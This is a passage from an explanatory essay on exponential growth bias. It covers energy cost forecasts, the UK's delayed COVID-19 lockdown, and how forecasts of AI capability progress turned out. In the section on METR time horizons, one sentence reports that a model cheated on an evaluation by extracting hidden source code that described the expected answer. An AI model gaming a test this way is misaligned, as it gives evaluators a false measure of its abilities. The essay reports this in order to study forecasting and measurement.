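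The people who chose the limits may still have been biased. A modeller who runs the model without a limit, sees 930 and finds it absurd may add a limit until the result looks reasonable. Another may add the same limit because factories and electricity grids cannot expand any faster. Readers cannot tell from the published curve which happened. The IEA scenario also describes what would happen under governments' stated policies, rather than forecasting what will happen. If governments later adopt stronger policies, solar capacity can exceed the scenario without any error in the model.

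The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Teaching modellers about exponential growth will not fix a model if an old limit remains in its code. Even after the limit is removed, someone may still reject the output as implausible. A developer that uses a model to forecast dangerous capabilities would need to check both the model's assumptions and the reasons people give for overruling its results.

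The pessimism about costs has also lasted a long time. *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) collects projections from 114 studies, including IEA outlooks going back to 2000, and cites recent research showing that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

Geothermal power suggests that energy experts don't always underestimate progress. In 2024 the IEA used expert judgments to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) examined seventy years of geothermal plants and found that costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of the world's installed capacity, though the estimate is uncertain (90% interval about 3% to 41%). Developers used the best sites first, and because the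 rock differs at each new site, less of what they learn in one place applies in another.

The newer designs behind much of the optimism may do better than the conventional plants for which there are cost data, and 2035 has not arrived. But Mueller and colleagues think even these designs are unlikely to repeat the rapid worldwide fall in the cost of solar. Raising expert forecasts by a fixed factor, based on the record for solar, would make this forecast worse.

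### Trend lines compared with judgment

Instead of asking experts, forecasters can fit a formula to past data and extend it. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with actual costs after that date. They repeated this for many dates to measure how the errors grew with the length of the forecast.

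The most accurate formula was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost is B × x^(−w), where x is the total number of units produced, B is a constant and w measures how quickly costs fall. A generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate. It gives the cost as B × e^(−mt), where t is time and m is the rate of decline.

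The two laws perform similarly because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law also gives an exponential decline in cost over time, with m = w × g. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years and the cost falls by about 7% a year. The laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing at a steady rate, but that rarely happened in the data.

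A more complicated formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made poor predictions, because its extra flexibility let it fit random variation. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Even the good formulas become uncertain over long periods. Using data from 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The margin of error was a factor of about two for 2020 and about five for 2030. The sample may also make the formulas look more accurate than they are, because it included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, and failed technologies are less likely to leave such a record.

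In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from trend lines, and checked both against the costs in 2019. The trend lines did better overall, but both underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies.

Exponential growth bias is an error of human intuition, so it cannot explain why the fitted formulas underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think that changes in policy and markets probably sped up progress beyond the earlier trend. Those changes also surprised the experts, so only the part of their error that exceeds the formulas' error might reflect biased judgment. Even that part could have other causes, such as reluctance to make a forecast that colleagues would find extreme.

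A trend line is therefore a useful check on expert opinion for someone setting a trigger, although its forecasts can be too low when growth speeds up. It also needs a series of past measurements on a consistent scale. Nagy and colleagues had at least ten years of data for each technology, but a newly recognised dangerous capability may have only a few test results.

### How soon experts find out that they are wrong

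McAndrew and Reich's epidemic modellers also predicted, at the start of each week, how many COVID-19 cases the United States would have confirmed by the end of it. In the first four surveys, the group's median was on average 51% too low, which means it missed about one doubling in less than a week. Over the next nine surveys, the average error was 2.5%.

The most obvious reason for the improvement is that the modellers learned the result of each forecast within days. Teichman and Zamir report that laboratory participants also become very accurate when they see the correct answer after every guess. But the data improved too. Testing for the virus was scarce at first, so the number of confirmed cases depended on the supply of tests as well as on the spread of infection. The epidemic also slowed during the spring, and slow growth is easier to forecast. The 2.5% figure makes the later forecasts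 look better than they were, because it is an average in which overestimates offset underestimates.

The modellers' ranges were useful sooner than their medians. All 13 of the group's 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the reported number, including those from the first four weeks. An official who prepared for the upper end of the range would have been ready from the start, without waiting for the experts to correct their medians.

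Energy modellers have had much longer to correct their assumptions and have done so more slowly. They can compare each year's solar installations with their earlier projections, but the result for 2050 is decades away, and they can easily attribute a single year above the projection to a temporary effect of subsidies. A modeller whose forecast for the coming weekend is half the true figure can't explain away the error like this, because the result is known by Monday.

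The correction in McAndrew and Reich's surveys took four weeks. That is fast for a profession, but in an epidemic where cases double every three days, four weeks is long enough for them to multiply by more than 600.

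## Why governments act late on fast growth

In March 2020, while McAndrew and Reich's modellers were still correcting their forecasts, governments had to decide whether to close schools and order people to stay at home, and most acted late. Teichman and Zamir blame exponential growth bias for part of the delay and describe two ways it can affect policy. Officials may misjudge the growth themselves, or they may judge it correctly but answer to voters who misjudge it and would see an early, expensive measure as an overreaction.

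The remedy depends on why ministers delay. Teaching them about doubling would do little if they already understand it but fear the voters. Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that researchers have not begun to separate delay caused by ministers' own misjudgment from delay caused by fear of voters. Lammers and colleagues found that Americans supported social distancing more once they estimated the growth of the virus more accurately, but this does not show whether any government would have acted sooner.

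It is hard to tell whether officials acted late because they misjudged the growth or because they expected the public to misjudge it. In New York City, the mayor put off closing public schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. Either explanation could account for the delay, but the mayor may also have worried about parents who had to work.

Teichman and Zamir concede that nobody can make strong causal claims about the bias's effect on policy. The experiments test individuals, whereas a government's decision passes through advisers, departments and committees. A late response is consistent with the bias, but poor data or fear of the cost would also produce one. Telling these causes apart requires a detailed record of who believed what and when. The United Kingdom has such a record because a public inquiry has published many of the papers and minutes from early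 2020.

### The United Kingdom from January to March 2020

Some scientists warned officials in January. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse consulted two colleagues, Jeremy Farrar and Neil Ferguson, who were in touch with the chief advisers in England, and then wrote to Scotland's chief medical officer. In a book extract that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, Woolhouse recalls receiving a polite reply that everything was under control. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January.

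In her November 2025 statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, calls February "a lost month". The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population, but none of them responded faster.

On 8 March, Italy locked down much of its north. By then the UK had 273 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to a passage of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet. On 11 March, SAGE described the current strategy as mitigation in a paper for the health department (published in part by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Mitigation meant slowing the spread enough for hospitals to cope, without trying to stop it. Until then, ministers were largely following the approach in their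 advisers' papers.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than estimated and that a mitigation strategy could leave the health service overwhelmed. That day, an official from the Prime Minister's office sat in on a meeting of scientific advisers and wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a notepad, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. On 16 March, the government advised people to avoid social contact and told households with symptoms to isolate. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

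The advisers also had to correct their estimate of the doubling time. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he and others changed their minds about the growth rate over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. The correction had not yet reached the Prime Minister's papers on 18 March, when Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told him in a paper that numbers were doubling every five to six days (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 intensive care beds, and Whitty expected the rest to fill in 15 days.

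Whitty's arithmetic was correct, but the doubling time he used was too long. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, or 15 to 18 days at that rate. Someone extrapolating in a straight line from the rise of 50 patients over the previous five or six days would have expected the beds to last more than two months. By the lockdown, SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was three to four days, which shortens three doublings to between 9 and 12 days.

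Other people in government noticed that the figures were wrong. A committee heard that the doubling time was slightly under five days, and someone at the meeting objected that deaths and intensive care cases were not doubling at that rate, according to minutes from those weeks published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 20 March, the government's group of epidemic modellers, SPI-M-O (2020), advised that intensive care admissions were rising too fast to fit its earlier estimate that each infected person infected 2.4 others. It could not rule out a number above 3.

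The death figures support the same conclusion. The report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, records almost 300 deaths by the time of the lockdown, more than 100 of them in the previous two days. A rise from about 200 to 300 in two days implies a doubling time of roughly three and a half days.

A correct doubling time would have given ministers a more urgent warning, but they had no time to wait even on the wrong one. SPI-M-O estimated that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. On Whitty's figures, a measure introduced on 18 March would therefore have begun to help at about the time London's beds ran out, or up to a week later. In the same paper, Whitty told the Prime Minister that SAGE would understand the effect of the existing measures better in two to three weeks, but waiting for that evidence would have used up all the remaining time.

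### What a week was worth

Hallett reports that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave (up to 1 July) by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London.

Teichman and Zamir cite two American estimates. Sen Pei and colleagues calculated how many reported infections and deaths the United States would have avoided by 3 May 2020 if social distancing had started a week earlier. Oguzhan Alagoz and colleagues simulated New York City and estimated 203,261 cases by 31 May with measures on the actual dates, 41,366 with measures a week earlier, and about 1.4 million with measures a week later.

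The last column of the table converts each reduction into doublings. Halving the total, for example, is worth one doubling.

| Place and outcome | Effect of acting a week earlier | Equivalent in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| England, deaths to 1 July | 48% fewer | 0.9 |
| United States, reported deaths to 3 May | 49% fewer | 1.0 |
| United States, reported infections to 3 May | 53% fewer | 1.1 |
| New York City, cases to 31 May | 80% fewer | 2.3 |

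If infections double every three and a half days, they double twice in a week, so acting a week earlier should cut the total by about 75%. The New York simulation gives roughly this result. The estimated reduction for England is much smaller, probably because people were already seeing less of each other after 16 March. An earlier lockdown would have replaced a week in which growth was already slowing.

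Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson reject the figure of 23,000 and argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, GB News). They have a point about certainty, because Hallett's statement gives a single figure with no range, and nobody can observe an epidemic that did not happen. The result also depends on how much of the fall in infections the modellers attribute to the lockdown rather than to changes people were already making by choice.

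The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If the lockdown slowed transmission, an earlier one would probably have prevented some deaths that spring. But the count stops on 1 July, so it cannot show how many of the people saved would have caught the virus in the autumn instead.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) rejects other critics' view that the governments should not have imposed a lockdown at all, because all four had clear advice that the growth would otherwise cause an unacceptable loss of life. But it also says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, so the lockdown itself may have been part of the harm caused by delay.

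### Separating the bias from other causes

Much of the delay came from poor data. Confirmed cases took up to three weeks to reach the health database then in use, according to Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date*, a digest of a news story about the report. If cases double every three and a half days, a week-old count is too low by a factor of 4, and a three-week-old count by a factor of 64. The count also missed most infections. As quoted in Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, the Inquiry found that officials failed to assume that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and so did not see how far it had spread undetected.

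A constant reporting delay makes the counts too low but leaves the doubling time unchanged, since every count is late by the same amount. A shortage of tests can distort both. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine tried to avoid this problem by using data on intensive care patients, who were much less likely to go uncounted. Even so, their *Nowcasting ICU Demand in England* names the doubling time as a key source of uncertainty in its predictions. Better intuition about growth might have made officials more worried about using old figures, but it would not have supplied the missing tests.

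Decision makers can misjudge growth by having the wrong rate or by failing to grasp what a known rate implies. Only the second error is exponential growth bias. The advisers made the first until mid-March, mainly because of measurement problems. A minister who looked at the 273 confirmed cases on 8 March might have assumed a doubling time of five days. Even at that slower rate, the number would pass 80% of the population after eighteen doublings, or within about three months, ignoring any levelling off. A minister with a good intuition for doubling would have found that alarming without any new data.

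Hallett's finding that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale and urgency of the threat is consistent with this second error, but does not prove that ministers made it. The health department had given them misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, and ministers who believed this could have understood the growth perfectly and still felt calm.

The assurances were wrong, and the lack of preparation also caused delay. The test and trace system was inadequate for a pandemic, and no government had a plan for imposing or ending a lockdown. A better intuition for exponential growth in January might have led officials to start preparing, but by mid-March it could not make up for the missing plans.

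Hospitals could not expand quickly enough to make up for this. Someone warned the committee that questioned the doubling time that cases would reach 1,200 in five to six days, then 2,600, then 5,000 two to three days later, according to its minutes (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). These were probably intensive care cases, since the minutes record 177,000 cases already in the system. The head of the National Health Service (NHS) answered that it was aiming for 500 new beds in the next week to ten days and 400 a week after that. Adding a fixed number of beds each week cannot keep up with doubling for long, however well the person in charge understands the problem.

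Fear of the harm restrictions do is the hardest cause of delay to separate from exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir point out that people easily grasp burdens they bear now, while the benefit of early action depends on growth they find hard to imagine. A government that understood the growth better would have seen that waiting could lead to a longer lockdown, so early restrictions would have seemed less harmful by comparison. But it would still have had to impose hardship while few people were ill.

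Another reason to delay, unrelated to misjudging growth, was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions that began too soon. In the second volume of the Inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) criticises a lack of accountability for the advice on behavioural fatigue.

Slow decisions account for some of the ten days between 13 and 23 March. With infections doubling every three to four days, unchecked spread would have multiplied them by between six and ten over that period. The government largely bypassed its Cabinet and set up new ministerial groups in mid-March. Vallance told the Inquiry that between March and May it was less clear how scientific advice reached those groups. But the Prime Minister's office heard the advice directly in regular meetings, so the unclear route probably affected the lockdown decision less than the many smaller decisions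 around it. Better intuition for exponential growth might have made people hurry, but it would not have clarified who had the authority to decide.

The autumn of 2020 is a rough test of how much each cause mattered. By then, testing and data had improved, scientists understood the virus better, and ministers had lived through one wave of exponential growth. If bad data and inexperience had caused most of the delay in March, the governments should have acted much faster in the autumn. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. In England, the government did not impose a short lockdown in September or early October, and ordered a longer one from 5 November. Hallett calls the repetition of these failings inexcusable.

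Ministers may still have misjudged the growth, since one bad experience may not correct a person's intuition. But the advice in Wales was explicit, and they could act on it without extrapolating a curve. So fear of cost and slow decision-making seem more likely explanations for those 18 days.

Scotland had much the same scientific knowledge but brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. When the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, all four governments were more cautious and postponed lifting restrictions to give the vaccination programme more time. According to the Inquiry, they had learned from the earlier waves. The decision was also easier, because keeping a restriction for a few more weeks demands less of a government than closing open schools and businesses.

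## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

AI capability has no obvious unit to count, unlike the infections whose doubling rate governments misjudged in March 2020. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that establishing whether AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and that no such scale exists.

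Researchers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. A benchmark score given as a percentage has to level off eventually, even if the ability behind it keeps growing exponentially. For example, a model that goes from 45% to 90% has doubled its score and can never double it again.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a measure with no maximum, called the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

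To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time people need, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x).

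Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When a task takes people exactly h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster. METR times people who are new to the task, as a newly hired contractor would be, and uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do any two hours of a professional's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

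METR first reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

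| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The choice of starting year makes more difference than anything else in the table, but the choice of tasks matters too. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on its new ones, for a largely overlapping set of models.

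The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024, which could explain some of the apparent speed-up after 2023.

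ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore more certain than the level. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

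The level has become harder to measure as models improve. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

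### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data fit a curve that is already levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its turning point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the month before, fell on 6 June 2025.

On this kind of curve, the turning point comes at half the ceiling. The leading models from around June 2025 had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the fitted ceiling must be between 3 and 4 hours.

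Later models exceeded the ceiling. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, with an uncertainty range of under 2 to 21 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling. Faisal reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at least ten times the ceiling, far more than the changes in METR's tasks could explain.

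Ge and colleagues' fitting method probably contributed to this. They minimised squared errors in minutes. Models from before June 2024 had horizons under ten minutes, so they could hardly affect the fit, and its shape depended on the last few points. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling the same weight. METR also objects that an S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data.

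Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to rule out. It defines the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from an AI system's basic training and one from later training to reason through problems step by step. Each ability follows its own S-curve. While both grow at 3% a week, the product grows at about 6%. When one levels off, growth falls to 3%, and when both do, it stops unless somebody finds a third source of improvement. Ge and colleagues put the turning points of the two curves at November 2024 and June 2026.

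A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not look like a plateau after June. But the model could fit that growth by adding a third S-curve, and then a fourth, so continued growth can't refute the general idea. Ge and colleagues say that they are not making their own forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They aimed to show how fragile the extrapolation is, and METR partly agrees with them on that.

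Progress may even have accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate uses a different capability index, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

### What forecasters predicted

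Older forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the following June and for later years. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, but a model reached 50.3% by June 2022. They also guessed too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, but too high on a benchmark of how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

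The Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The superforecasters did worse than the experts. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

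Another of the institute's studies concerned the kind of ability that if-then commitments cover. Around the start of 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but OpenAI released o3, which could do it, in April 2025.

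The median expert had put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI reached that level. These experts expected AI to reach it at least five years later than it did. The result does not show that the danger rose fivefold, because an AI that can solve test questions may not be able to guide a novice through the work.

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. These people were especially likely to expect fast progress. Most had some experience in AI, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

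The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, which included questions about METR's time horizon.

Some forecasts of the time horizon were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling would come faster than the last. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read its curve as showing a horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments for a horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate by August 2025, when GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

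The table gives median forecasts where a group made them.

| Forecaster and date | What they forecast | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Biology experts, around the start of 2025 | AI matches top virologists on a test | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too late |
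| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Accurate |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Accurate |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
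| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Too high |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Hard coding problems, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | Too low |
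| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about a working week by November | Too low |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too low |

### Benchmarks, money and general AI

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted benchmark scores well, with errors in both directions. They were less accurate about what the scores would lead to. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also be rated high if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training, and they had not expected that.

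Forecasters predicted half of AI companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. The same correction therefore cannot be applied to all forecasts of AI's effects on society. A developer that doubled every forecast because of the revenue result would have made the forecast of public concern even less accurate.

Forecasts can also be right about benchmark results but overestimate the work that models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time-horizon trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's figures, models used inside the companies succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long as Google's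 figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

Naam converts a different index into time horizons for the comparison, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. Some tasks that employees give to models may also be impossible. But OpenAI itself has reported weaker performance on its employees' tasks than on METR's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. METR's trend measures rapid improvement on tasks with checkable answers, so a forecaster who reads it as a measure of all work will predict too much progress.

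Nobody can yet score forecasts of when general AI will arrive. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and chose 2050 as the most likely year if that happens. The superforecasters chose 2047. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks does not show whose dates to trust, because in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

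Nine months after their first answers, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs more.

### How much of the error is exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias cannot explain the forecasts that were too high. *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's scenario expected growth to speed up more than it did. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, erred in both directions. After her January forecast of 24 hours began to look too low, she guessed in March that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. With a month of the year left, horizons are well short of that, at about a working week.

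Many of the underestimates have other causes too. The MATH forecast of 12.7% missed a jump. The best published score was 6.9% until the end of June 2022, when Google published a result of 50.3%. A week earlier, the forecast would have looked too high. The forecasters had no steady growth rate to misperceive.

LEAP's forecast for hard coding problems has a similar weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving 5 of 15 problems. The leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, solving a few more or less can make a forecast look accurate or badly wrong. Still, the median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed.

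The revenue forecast comes closer to a test of the bias, because revenue has no ceiling and many forecasters explained their reasoning. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which is exponential growth rather than a straight line, but the rate was too low. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. The survey also gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Starting from the right figure would have removed roughly half of the error, measured in doublings.

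Unclear wording seems to have mattered less. The survey asked for annualised revenue (the yearly total implied by the latest rate), but some people may have forecast the year's actual total instead. Of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two clearly used the actual total, while the other 22 didn't make clear which they used.

Epoch AI found that many forecasters who guessed low on Cybench expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Others said that the benchmark was hard, without extrapolating from its past trend.

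The LEAP questions about METR's time horizon offer the best test, because they covered both a quantity and a date. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of 216 days, or about seven months, the figure METR had published in March 2025. The forecast matched exponential growth, but at an outdated rate. At METR's more recent estimate of 131 days, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours, and at 89 days it would reach 11 hours.

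When asked for a date, the median expert said the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. If growth continued at the rate implied by their own forecast for 2026, it would get there in September 2027. Even if it grew by the same number of minutes each month, it would get there in September 2028.

The bias alone would not produce this, because even at its most extreme it treats growth as a straight line. The experts probably expected the trend to slow, or doubted that anyone would still be measuring it. The two medians may also come from different people. The superforecasters said 2028, the exact year that a straight line through their own numbers gives. That matches the bias, but a forecaster who expected a moderate slowdown would give the same answer.

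Even a correct extrapolation of the long-run trend would have been too low in 2026. In January, Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the figure to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. Both the fitted trend and people's forecasts were too low, as with the energy technologies in Meng's study.

Exponential growth bias probably contributed least to the error in the virology forecast, which bears most directly on safety commitments. The experts answered only a few months before o3 came out, which left little time for growth. Their forecast was off by five years, so they must have misjudged what models could already do. Giving the test to the newest models would have shown them how close the level was, but a better sense of doubling would not have corrected their mistake.

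## Which corrections work

Debiasing means any instruction, training, presentation or tool meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment. For exponential growth bias, it can help with only one part of a forecast, working out where a given growth rate leads.

Much of the evidence comes from 2020, when researchers could test people on coronavirus cases, which were growing fast and widely followed. In a typical trial, researchers give some participants a correction, ask all participants to guess a number of cases, and compare the groups' guesses.

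### A warning and a few steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three studies from the second half of March 2020. The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, which tested no correction, they guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They greatly underestimated how fast cases were growing, though they did not think the epidemic was small. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

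In the second study, some participants first read three sentences. The first two explained that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day and wrongly imagine a steady increase, and the third gave the actual US rate, with cases doubling every three days. These participants drew a steeper curve for the past week than the others did, though still not steep enough, and they supported social distancing more. But the study cannot show that a warning works by itself, because participants who read the warning were also given the doubling time.

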